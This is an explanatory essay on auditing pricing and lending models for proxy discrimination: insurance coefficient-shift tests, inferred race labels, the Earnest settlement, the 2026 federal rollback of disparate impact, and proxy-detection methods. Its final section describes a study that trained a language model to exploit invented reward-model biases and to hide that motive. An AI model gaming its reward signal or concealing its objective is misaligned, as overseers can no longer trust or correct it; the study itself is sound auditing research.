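The covariance, Cov(φ, φ′), measures how much the two estimates rise and fall together. Both regressions use the same quotes, so a sample that raises one estimate nearly always raises the other. The standard practice, however, is to treat the estimates as independent and leave this term out. Including it made the standard error of the shift 92% smaller on average, which implies a correlation of more than 0.99 if the two estimates are about equally precise.

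For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient shifted by 12.5%. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.0245, so the shift was only 1.3 standard errors from zero and not significant. The corrected formula gave a standard error of 0.0021, which put the shift 15.7 standard errors from zero. Across the whole dataset, no shifts were significant under the usual formula, but 34 were under the corrected one, and 16 of those were above the 10% threshold.

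Omitting the covariance is a real error, and a regulator who repeated it could clear insurers wrongly. But the 34 significant shifts are weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than they seem. By the formula above, each insurer's shift is its price gap (measured on a logarithmic scale) multiplied by δ, which depends on the zip codes rather than on the insurer. Huang and Hooker's results imply a δ of about 0.09 for all 34. The test has therefore mostly detected the price gap a second time, and any error in δ would affect all the verdicts together. Some of the insurers, such as State Farm's two, are also sister companies with the same or nearly the same prices.

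The 10% threshold gives some odd results for a related reason. It measures the shift relative to the original coefficient, which is smallest for insurers whose prices respond least to local claims costs. USAA Casualty was flagged for a shift of 11.5%, although its gap was only $35. The two State Farm companies had gaps of $92 but were not flagged, because their coefficients shifted by 7.4%.

The suspected proxy in these tests was the average claims cost in each zip code, the only rating variable in the public data. Huang and Hooker also treat it as a legitimate reason for higher prices when they measure the gap. It comes from state records, not from any insurer's model, so a flag does not identify a feature that an insurer could remove.

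Huang and Hooker acknowledge other limits and present the study as an illustration of their method. The results describe neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, and the minority label comes from the census. The claims data are from 2012 to 2014, but the quotes are from 2017. On average, the regressions explained only 44% of the variation in an insurer's prices. Some of the gap may be due to approved rating factors that the researchers could not see.

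The industry's main objection, made by James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute in 2017, is that average losses across all insurers are a poor measure of the risk any one insurer faces. An insurer whose customers in minority areas are unusually costly would wrongly appear to be overcharging. This is a good reason to be careful about any single company's result, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole pattern, because insurers cannot all have customers who cost more than their area's average.

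### When the auditor has to guess people's race

Most tests of individual customers face another problem, because insurers do not record race. Colorado's draft would have them infer it with a method called BIFSG, short for Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s and first name f who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (the same product added up over all groups)

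The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The other two are the share of the group with that first name and the share living in that area. The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other.

Xin and colleagues checked how well such guesses work in a test of insurance prices. They used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, and matched each voter with the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. They then assigned each voter to the most likely group.

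About 81% of the labels were correct, but errors were common enough to matter. Of the 379,681 voters labelled black, 82,036 had described themselves as white, and 140,072 voters who had described themselves as black were labelled white.

Such errors mix the groups. When voters were grouped by their own answers, black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. If the labelling errors were otherwise unrelated to prices, the group labelled black would average only $2.08 above the true white average, because many of its members are white. The group labelled white would average $0.37 above it, mainly because some of its members are black. The measured gap would then be $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71, about a third too small.

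The labels actually produced a gap of $3.42, which is 29% too large. Labelling errors depend on where people live. Black voters in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white, and white voters in mostly black areas are more likely to be labelled black. The labels therefore partly measure the neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods affect premiums. After adjusting for age, gender and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still too large, at $2.27 with the labels compared with $1.74 with the voters' own answers. For Asian voters, the labels made the unadjusted gap too small ($1.77, compared with $2.04).

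These premiums vary only with zip code, age and gender, so errors linked to location have an unusually large influence. The exaggeration might be smaller for prices that also reflect each person's driving record. But an auditor who has only the inferred labels cannot easily tell whether they make a gap look too large or too small.

Mislabelling could distort the coefficient-shift test even more. In the example above, where membership accounts for part of the claims difference, adding the true A lowers the coefficient on Z from $25 to $9. If the auditor instead adds a label that is right for 80% of each group, with errors unrelated to Z, the coefficient falls only to about $22, because Z still predicts membership better than the label does. The shift is then just over 10% of the original coefficient, compared with 64% when the true A is added.

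Xin and colleagues conclude that tests based on inferred race should be used as diagnostic tools, not as definitive measures of discrimination. One alternative they discuss is having a trusted third party hold people's real demographic data and run the comparison without sharing the data with the insurer.

### What insurers may charge for

Insurers can argue that a premium is the price of expected claims. If a feature predicts higher claims, the people who have it cost more to insure, whatever else the feature correlates with. An insurer that ignores the feature has to charge its lower-risk customers more, and a competitor that uses it can then offer those customers a better price. Many useful features also correlate with some protected attribute, so banning features for that correlation alone could leave insurers with very few to use in setting prices.

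Colorado's law accepts much of this argument because it compares the harm to a group with the insurer's losses. In the example where Z accounts for $9 and membership for $20, members pay $20 more on average but cost the insurer $27.20 more. The price gap is no larger than the claims gap, so the insurer would probably pass the law's test. Yet $16 of the $25 charge for Z comes from its correlation with membership, which the insurer could not lawfully charge for directly. Z does predict claims, but that does not answer the complaint that it does so partly by standing in for the group.

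An insurer can't use this defence for a factor that predicts how much customers are willing to pay. In 2020, The Markup and Consumer Reports investigated a plan that Allstate had filed in Maryland to move existing customers gradually to new premiums based on updated risk estimates. They concluded that customers who were already paying the most would face larger increases than others whose estimated risk had changed by a similar amount. A customer's current premium may reveal who is unlikely to shop around, even though it looks like a neutral factor in such a plan. Maryland's regulator rejected the plan.

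The coefficient-shift test would be hard to apply to such a case because nobody records willingness to pay, so an auditor cannot add it to the regression. The auditor can instead compare customers for whom the insurer's own risk estimates imply the same price change. If the insurer raises some of their premiums more than others, risk cannot explain the difference. This test requires access to the insurer's estimates, which the auditor cannot get from quotes alone.

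## Lending: what inspecting inputs and explanations has shown

When an American lender rejects a credit application, it has to tell the applicant why. Credit law also restricts the facts a lender may consider, and for almost fifty years, until 2026, federal regulators interpreted the law as limiting unequal outcomes too.

### Two legal routes and a duty to give reasons

The main statute against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. The Fair Housing Act separately covers home loans. Borrowers have traditionally had two ways to prove discrimination.

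One is to show disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The clearest case is a model that uses race as an input, but a lender is also liable if it picks a neutral-looking criterion to keep a group out. The other is to show disparate impact, which does not require intent. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes the disparate impact test that federal regulators used until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abolished it with this rule. Under that test, a practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group could be unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less disparate way. Applying the test to a lending model means measuring the gap between groups, asking whether the model's predictions justify it, and looking for another model that predicts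 about as well with a smaller gap.

A disparate-impact claim therefore starts from an outcome test. These tests are easier to run for mortgages than for car insurance, because federal law makes mortgage lenders report applicants' race. Other lenders, like insurers, often have to infer it.

Whichever route a borrower takes, a refusal notice must give the specific reasons for the decision. The notice is therefore a short explanation of one output, much like a list of attribution scores, and it can be accurate and still leave out a proxy. Suppose an applicant loses 30 points for low income, 25 for high debts, and 3 for each of 20 minor facts that correlate weakly with race. A notice that gives the two largest reasons will list income and debts, which account for 55 lost points, and omit the minor facts, which together account for 60.

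Each notice also covers only one person. An auditor could collect thousands of notices and compare the reasons given to each group, but this would work only if the notices were correct.

### What happens when a regulator removes an input

In older lending cases, nobody could inspect the reasoning of the people who set the price. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes lawsuits from around 2008 over mortgages sold by brokers, who could charge more than the mortgage company's base rate and had an incentive to do so. Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid more than others, even after allowing for the base rate. The lawsuits treated the brokers' decisions as a black box and challenged the companies' policy of giving them discretion.

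A lender can guarantee that an algorithm never receives an applicant's race, but not that a loan officer who has met the applicant is unaware of it. Gillis and Spiess argue that this guarantee satisfies only a narrow reading of discrimination law, because the remaining inputs include proxies for race, and large datasets make the problem worse. If a regulator responds by banning more inputs, the gap in loan prices between racial groups can grow.

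Gillis and Spiess based their simulation on real mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The data record whether each applicant got a loan but not whether the borrower repaid it, so they simulated the risk of default using the approvals and overall default rates. They warn readers not to treat the results as facts about real lending. Any bias in the 1990 approvals could also have carried over into the simulated risks. The simulation can show that a ban may backfire, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

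In an invented example, a lender has 800 majority and 200 minority applicants. In both groups, applicants who have ever paid their rent late default 16% of the time, and the rest default 4% of the time. Late payment is twice as common among minority applicants, so a regulator suspects it is a proxy for race and bans lenders from using it.

The lender retrains its model, which now relies on the length of each applicant's credit history. All 60 applicants who have paid rent late have short histories, but so do 100 who have always paid on time. Together, these 160 applicants have a default rate of 8.5%, and the new model assigns that risk to each of them.

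| | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who have paid rent late | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Applicants with a short credit history | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Average predicted risk, using late rent | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0.6 points |
| Average predicted risk after the ban | 4.45% | 5.8% | 1.35 points |

The ban has more than doubled the gap and made the model less accurate. Most of the harm falls on the 60 minority applicants with short histories who never paid late. Their predicted risk has risen from 4% to 8.5%.

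Feature attribution would have encouraged this mistake. Late rent accounts for all the variation in the original model's predicted risk, so attribution assigns the whole 0.6-point gap to it. That is correct for the original model, but it doesn't show what training would produce without the feature. After the ban, attribution would show only the length of credit history, which looks like an ordinary factor for a lender to consider. To discover the problem, an auditor has to retrain the model and compare the two groups' predictions before and after.

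Gillis and Spiess also argue that many machine-learning methods give no general answer to which variables are important, because the law has not defined "important." In the example, late rent is the most important feature if importance means influence on predictions, but not if it means how much removing a feature would reduce the gap, because removing late rent makes the gap larger.

They therefore favour testing the prices themselves. An algorithm gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, so a regulator can test a pricing rule in a controlled setting before any customer pays the prices it sets. Testing also allows a fair comparison of lenders. Suppose a second lender uses the same rule as the first did after the ban, but only 20% of its minority applicants have short histories. Its gap would be 0.45 points, a third as large, so its rule would seem much fairer to anyone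 comparing the two lenders' actual customers. Running both rules on one set of applicants would show that they are identical.

This is a good way to compare rules, but the result depends on which applicants the regulator chooses. The gap among a lender's own customers may be larger or smaller. The regulator also needs some assurance that the lender will keep using the rule it submitted.

### Earnest and the school default rate

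In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office, describes the lender's inputs, explanations and internal checks. Earnest denied the allegations.

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. Its first model for these loans was a scorecard. Staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default, and applicants with higher scores got better rates. Until 13 September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college.

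The variable describes the college's former students, not the applicant. Two nurses with the same salary, debts and payment record could receive different scores because one went to a college where 3% of borrowers default and the other to one where 12% do. If black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, they will lose more points on average, even when their finances are just as good. The Attorney General alleged that the variable had a disparate impact on approvals and loan terms, and that black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised. The settlement does not give the size of the gap.

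Any audit that listed the model's inputs would have found the default rate, and feature attribution would have given it a score. Like Z in Model 1, it is a single visible feature with its own weight. But neither the list nor the score would have shown how the penalty affected different racial groups, which requires an outcome test. According to the Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy called for written certification to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but no employee ever sent one.

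The refusal notices would have misled an auditor. When Earnest employees turned down an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational variables the models used, such as the default rate, the college's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without seeing how it had reached its decision.

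So an applicant whom the model rejected largely because of her college could have received a notice that gave a different reason. The allegations describe a defective menu of reasons, not a plan to hide the variable, but the effect on someone reading explanations to find a proxy is much the same as that of fairwashing.

Other allegations involved people's decisions as well as models. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendations on approvals and prices, with no written policy on when to do so. They could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm, for example, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, a rule that an auditor could have found by reading it. The Attorney General alleged that this rule created a risk of unequal outcomes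 by national origin.

A new model can also learn an old proxy from past human decisions. Earnest started making new student loans in 2019, and the Attorney General alleged that it designed its model for them, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If those decisions included any from before September 2017, the new model could have learned to penalise the same applicants through other features, such as the type of degree.

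The settlement partly addresses the risk of substitution. It bars Earnest from using the default rate or an obvious replacement, the college's rank, in any current or future model, but Earnest may still use degree type. Earnest must also test its lending models for compliance with fair lending law every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It has to keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and, for loans that go ahead, the repayment history. With those records, an auditor could compare groups and check whether a suspect feature predicts default.

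The terms also require Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that every reason in every refusal notice is accurate. This should correct the problem with the menu, but accurate reasons alone will not reveal a gap between groups. The term that lets the Attorney General demand raw data about Massachusetts customers is probably more useful for that.

### The end of the federal effects test

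The Attorney General's main claim about the default rate was disparate impact. Such a federal claim would be much harder to bring now. The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Since 1977, the regulation had indicated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit decisions, but the new text states that the Act provides for no such test. Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they work as proxies that someone "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

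The legal dispute is mostly about wording. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to results as well as motives and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such wording, making it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and only bans discriminating "on the basis of" race and the other grounds.

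Opponents of the rule cite a Senate report on the 1976 law, which states that courts are free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They add that the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans, which also lacks wording about effects. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption that would be pointless without such liability, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and the few federal appeals courts that have considered it either assumed the answer or gave little analysis.

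The CFPB and its critics also disagreed about what the test does in practice. The CFPB worried that lenders who fear liability would consider race when designing their policies, which the Act is supposed to prevent. Critics responded that the agency gave no examples of lenders doing so. Many also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that deliberate proxies remain illegal, that disparate-impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit, and that in any case Congress had made the choice.

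That answer does not address the critics' point about trained models. If a lender trains a model only for accuracy and the model learns to rely on stand-ins for race, nobody has designed them as proxies. The lender could still be liable if it discovered them and kept using them as proxies, but this gives it a reason not to look for them. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue inferring applicants' race to check their own models. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide how far statistical gaps can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

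Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Rouzer (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups had sued on 29 October to overturn the CFPB's rule. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second challenge. The rule still appears to be in force in early December, although a court could strike it down.

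Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some states' own laws. The change matters most for loans unrelated to housing, such as those Earnest makes. Massachusetts argued that using the default rate broke the federal credit statute and therefore state consumer law. It also argued that the practice was unfair under state law regardless of the federal statute. The first argument would probably fail under the new rule, but the second might still succeed. The rule would leave the allegations about refusal notices largely unaffected, since lenders must still give specific reasons.

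Under the new federal rule, a borrower who challenges a neutral-looking variable has to show why the lender chose or kept it. A gap in approvals may support such a case, but neither the gap nor an attribution score can show motive. Internal records are more likely to show it. In the Earnest investigation, the Attorney General's staff obtained messages in which employees discussed individual underwriters' biases.

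## Tests that separate a target from its proxies

A company's internal messages may reveal why it kept a feature, but a training program writes none, so an auditor has to infer what it was tracking from the data and the resulting model. The auditor can do this only where a target and its proxy differ. In Model 1, feature Z matches group membership for 90% of customers, and for them a charge for Z looks exactly like a charge for membership. Among the other 10%, non-members who have Z pay the extra $25 and members who lack it do not, which shows that the model charges for Z. An auditor has to find such cases in the data or create them.

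That establishes what the model responds to. To learn why training put a charge on Z, the auditor also needs to know whether Z and membership affect claims differently.

### Deleting proxies and refitting the model

Model 2 spreads the same $20 gap over 25 weak proxies. Each adds $4 to the premium and is 20 percentage points more common among members. If an auditor deletes one and leaves the other weights alone, the gap becomes

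24 × 0.2 × $4 = $19.20

Deleting any one feature removes at most 4% of the gap, so an auditor who tests the 25 features one at a time and looks for a large drop will clear them all.

If the insurer then refits the model, the remaining weights can rise to restore the full $20. Each needs to rise only from $4 to about $4.17. The gap's return doesn't prove that the training process pursues membership, though it might appear to by the substitution criterion, because the gap can also return for other reasons.

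Suppose the insurer's training picks the weighted sum that predicts claims with the smallest average squared error. Model 2 could then have arisen in two ways. Perhaps members cost $39.20 more than other customers and the 25 features have no effect of their own. Or perhaps each feature really adds $4 to claims and membership adds nothing. Either way, training gives each feature a weight of $4. If the auditor deletes some features and k remain, refitting gives each one a weight of

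$196 / (24 + k)

This formula is also the same either way. The original model already predicted claims as well as any weighted sum of the 25 features could, so refitting with fewer features reproduces its prices as closely as those features allow.

| | Gap after deleting 1 feature | Gap after deleting 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No refit | $19.20 | $8.00 |
| Refit for accuracy, if only membership affects claims | $19.60 | $11.53 |
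| Refit for accuracy, if only the features affect claims | $19.60 | $11.53 |
| Refit to keep the gap at $20 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

A partial return of the gap is therefore weak evidence of pursuit, because it happens even when membership has no effect on claims. It counts as evidence only if the training objective rewards tracking membership. Training for accuracy does this when adding membership to the features improves predictions of claims. The auditor can check by adding membership to a regression that predicts claims, as in the coefficient-shift test. The 25 weights fall from $4 to zero if only membership matters, and stay at $4 if only the features do. A full return of the gap would instead suggest that someone had built the gap itself into the objective. A full return is much easier to see when the auditor deletes many features at once.

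### Searching for proxies in combination

Deleting all 25 proxies together would remove the whole gap, but the auditor first has to find out which features to delete together. The detection algorithm of Datta and colleagues checks every part of a program for proxy use, which occurs when a part is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. The algorithm needs the program's code and a sample of people whose protected attribute is known.

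The algorithm ignores the order of terms in a sum, so it can check any group of terms in Model 2. With 26 terms, counting the ordinary rating factor, there are about 67 million groups. The algorithm can miss weak proxies that are in separate parts of a program, such as different branches of a decision tree.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, offer a faster search for models that are weighted sums. They let a component include any fraction, from 0 to 1, of each feature's contribution:

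P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

Here β is the model's weight on a feature and α is the fraction of that weight included in P. The association of P with the protected attribute is the squared correlation between the two. The influence of P is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. The algorithm adjusts the fractions for all the features together to find those that give P the greatest influence while keeping its association above a threshold.

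| Part of Model 2 | Association with membership | Influence on price |
|---|---|---|
| One weak proxy | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| All 25 weak proxies | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary rating factor | 0 | 0.34 |

Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05. At 0.05, each of the 25 weak proxies falls below the threshold on both measures, but together they far exceed it on both.

In real data, a combination of inputs can also be a stronger proxy than any single input. Yeom and colleagues trained a weighted sum to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The single input most closely tied to racial makeup had an association of 0.73 with it, while a component of the model built from 58 inputs had an association of 0.85.

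They also examined the list that Chicago police used to rate people's risk of involvement in a shooting, and found only weak proxies for race. That result is less secure because they did not have the police model. They instead fitted a weighted sum to its scores, which explained about 80% of the variation, and a surrogate with that much error could have missed a proxy.

The exact search can fail to finish, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version that runs in under a second. It never misses a proxy that meets the definition, but it can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence. In the Chicago data, it overestimates by three to four times. Both versions use only the model and its inputs, so they would flag Model 2 whether or not the 25 features raise claims.

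### Removing the information from every feature

An auditor who cannot see a model's weights can alter its inputs instead. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) change every feature just enough that it no longer helps predict the protected attribute, then run the existing model on the altered records. If the outputs change, the model was using information related to that attribute.

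In Model 2, 60% of members and 40% of non-members have each of the 25 features. The smallest change that makes the groups alike is to bring both to 50%. To do this, the auditor removes the feature from one in six of the members who have it and adds it for one in six of the non-members who lack it. After the auditor has done this for all 25 features, the average charge for them is $50 in each group, so the gap is zero. Altering only one feature would have reduced the gap to just $19.20.

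Adler and colleagues tested the method on data with known proxies. Three features carried the same information: a row number, its double and its negative. A decision tree trained on the data used only the row number, so shuffling the other two had no effect on its answers. But removing any one feature's information from the whole dataset cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would achieve.

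A decision tree that predicted incomes from census data gave a similar result. Shuffling the column for sex changed almost none of its predictions, but removing information about sex from every column changed 13% of them. The other columns included marital status and relationship, which reveal a lot about a person's sex.

The procedure alters each column separately, so it may leave some information behind, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half of members and half of non-members have feature S, and the same is true of feature T, but members always have both features or neither, while non-members always have exactly one. Neither feature alone predicts membership, so the procedure changes nothing. But the two together identify members perfectly, and a model could charge customers who have both or neither.

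The method also removes legitimate information. If Z in Model 1 records hard braking, evening it out across the groups hides some of that braking and makes predictions worse, even though group membership has no effect on claims. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model uses information correlated with membership, but not why that information helps.

### Predicting membership from attribution scores

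Attribution scores can reveal a combined proxy if the auditor analyses them together. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) define equal treatment as the scores having the same distribution in every protected group. They test for it by training a second model, called an inspector, to predict people's group from their scores.

The inspector's performance is measured by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Model 2, an inspector given the score for one weak proxy can reach only 0.60, but one given the scores for all 25 can reach about 0.92.

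This test is stricter than comparing average prices. Scores add up to the price, so if they have the same joint distribution in both groups, the prices must have the same distribution too. But prices can match even when the scores clearly differ, because a model could charge members $10 more through one feature and $10 less through another.

The test does not measure the size of the price gap. If Model 2 charged one cent for each weak proxy instead of $4, the gap would be five cents, but a good inspector could still reach an AUC of 0.92 because the scores would contain the same information on a smaller scale. An auditor should therefore report the price gap alongside the AUC.

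The inspector needs people's group labels but not their later claims. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses this advantage to check models already in use before anyone knows the outcomes. But without claims data, the inspector cannot distinguish a feature that causes losses from one that stands in for the group.

### Averaging over the protected attribute

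Discrimination-free pricing uses claims to make that distinction. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, start by estimating μ(x, d), the expected claims of a customer with permitted features x in group d. A price that ignores the group is then equivalent to

Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The sum runs over the groups. P(d | x) is the share of customers with features x who belong to group d, so this price depends partly on what the features reveal about membership. The discrimination-free price replaces that share with a fixed one that is the same for everybody:

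Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The simplest choice for P*(d) is the group's share of all customers.

In an invented health insurance example, women are 45% of customers but 85% of smokers, and they make more claims than men whether or not they smoke.

| Claims per customer | Women | Men | Price that ignores sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

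Smokers pay 0.229 under the price that ignores sex, partly because most of them are women. Using the same mix of women and men for everyone lowers their price to 0.200. They still pay more than non-smokers because smoking raises claims within each sex.

These prices would bring in 110.77, but claims total 112. The insurer can close the shortfall by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 45%. Women's share of the total cost falls to 45.7%, from 47.8% when the insurer ignores sex, although they account for 53.6% of claims. This moves some of the cost to men, which insurers may object to.

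For Model 2, the method distinguishes the two explanations that refitting could not. If only membership affects claims, expected claims within each group do not depend on the 25 features, so the discrimination-free price gives them no weight and the $20 gap disappears. If the features cause the claims, averaging over membership changes nothing and the gap remains. The auditor need not know which features work together, because the method adjusts the whole price.

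Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turn this into an audit score. They find the price free of proxy discrimination that comes closest to the insurer's actual price, then calculate

PD = average squared difference between the two prices / variance of the actual price

A price counts as free of proxy discrimination only if it is a constant plus a weighted combination of the groups' expected claims, with the same weights for every customer. The weights cannot be negative or add up to more than one. PD runs from 0 to 1, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing how the insurer set its prices. If the ordinary factor in Model 2 really costs the insurer $20, PD is 0.66 when only membership affects the rest of the claims, and zero when only the features do.

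In real motor insurance data, Lindholm and colleagues found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group, especially its younger drivers. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a similar finding by the same researchers, that standard pricing models would charge young members of one minority more than if ethnicity had no influence on prices. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to handle several protected attributes at once.

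The method depends on accurate estimates of expected claims. If the data omit a relevant factor that differs between the groups, such as mileage, the estimates will attribute its effect to group membership. The auditor may then mistake an ordinary risk factor for proxy discrimination.

### When a proxy and its target always agree

All these methods need some customers for whom proxy and target differ. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, every customer with a degree from a girls' college is a woman, so the insurer has no data on men with that degree from which to estimate their claims. If other customers have degrees from a boys' college, no fixed weights for women and men solve the problem. The insurer can drop the college from its model, or assume that sex has the same effect whatever college a person attended. That assumption may be reasonable, but the insurer cannot test it with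 these data.

No behavioural test can distinguish a model that applies a rule to a target T from one that applies the same rule to a proxy P if P equals T on every input the auditor can test. The two models will give identical outputs on those inputs, so more queries or better statistics will not help. A near-perfect match causes much the same problem in practice. If P and T agree for 99% of customers, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten for whom they differ, and only those customers can help the auditor tell the models apart.

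The difference between the rules may not matter much while both charge each customer the same price. A regulator concerned only with current prices can judge the gap without deciding which rule produced it.

A model that charges by college and one that charges by sex will set different prices once college no longer matches sex. If the girls' college begins to admit men, only the first will give its male graduates the women's price. Retraining may also reveal whether the insurer wants accurate predictions or wants to charge women more. An audit of the model's outputs before the change could not have predicted either result, so the auditor should repeat it when new kinds of customer appear.

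### Labels, test cases and retraining

Most of these tests require people's group labels, which insurers usually lack. This requirement is especially awkward for discrimination-free pricing, because the insurer has to collect information it may not use to set an individual's price. Datta and colleagues argue that auditors may reasonably infer protected attributes because they do so to prevent misuse, but errors in those inferences will weaken or bias the tests.

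Group labels for only some customers may be enough. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) train a neural network that receives only permitted features and estimates a customer's claims separately for each possible group. The network also learns to predict which group a customer belongs to when the label is missing, so that customer's claims records can still be used for training. It did much better than a network trained only on the labelled customers, especially when most labels were missing. However, the test used artificial data, and real customers who disclose their ethnicity may differ from those who don't in ways the simulation left out.

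Auditors who create their own test cases can also produce impossible customers. For example, giving men and women the same mix of values in a relationship column could create women whose relationship status is "husband". Auditors can limit the problem by favouring changes that occur in real records, but those may be rare when the proxy closely tracks the target.

Retraining a small pricing model takes little compute, and deleting each weak proxy in Model 2 separately would take only 25 refits, but trying every combination would take more than 33 million. Deleting one feature also changes the other weights by only about eight cents, while claims can differ by thousands of dollars between customers, so the auditor would need a lot of data to detect the change. It is more practical to use a joint search to choose a group of suspected proxies, delete them together, and refit several times.

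## From a forbidden attribute to a forbidden goal

Deleting and refitting works for an insurance auditor because the law names the attributes that features might stand in for. Developers of language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, have a similar worry but no such list. Training may leave a chatbot with a goal its developer ruled out, such as saying whatever earns a high rating when the developer wanted honest advice. Honest advice often earns a high rating too, so the two goals will produce many of the same answers.

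The lesson from pricing seems to apply to goals by analogy. Like race in a model with no race column, a goal is not an input, but many permitted inputs correlate with it. An audit that scores only the inputs may therefore miss the goal.

### Testing the analogy

A goal is usually not an input to a chatbot. The input is text from the user and the developer, and unless someone writes the goal into the developer's instructions, no word in that text can receive an attribution score for it. But a goal differs from race in being a fact about the model rather than the customer. A pricing model may contain nothing that corresponds to race, as in Model 2, which just adds up 25 small charges. If a goal shapes a chatbot's answers, something in the chatbot's weights must produce that effect, so an auditor who can inspect the weights has a chance of finding it.

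The claim about correlation needs rewording. Zip code can correlate with race because race differs from one customer to the next, but a model's goal may be the same in every conversation, and a constant cannot correlate with anything. The action that serves the goal varies with the request. If recipes with chocolate and poems with an extra verse get high ratings, a model whose goal is high ratings serves it by adding chocolate to a recipe and a verse to a poem.

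This makes the problem worse for attribution, because SHAP measures each value against the average, so anything with the same value in every case scores zero, however large its weight. Even if an auditor could add the goal as an extra column, it would score zero when conversations were compared only with one another. The auditor would need to compare them with cases where the goal was absent.

The last premise, that scoring inputs reveals only inputs, is true but limited. If a chatbot recommends chocolate for a soup, the highest scores will presumably go to words such as "ingredient" and "soup", whether the chatbot is pursuing a goal or has merely picked up a bad habit. But auditors can also examine a model's internal parts, which might include something that represents the goal. To test this approach, they need a model with a known goal.

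### A model trained to please its graders

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study of such a model organism. The study starts from a common way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, called a reward model, learns to imitate people's judgements of answers, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and a chatbot can exploit a systematic error, or bias, in it.

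The researchers invented 52 such biases. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. Others were that they favour poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself, and that they favour answers about law that urge the reader to call 911.

The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on invented documents that presented all 52 biases as real. This alone did not make the model act on them, so the researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. At first the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score, so they also trained it never to give that reason.

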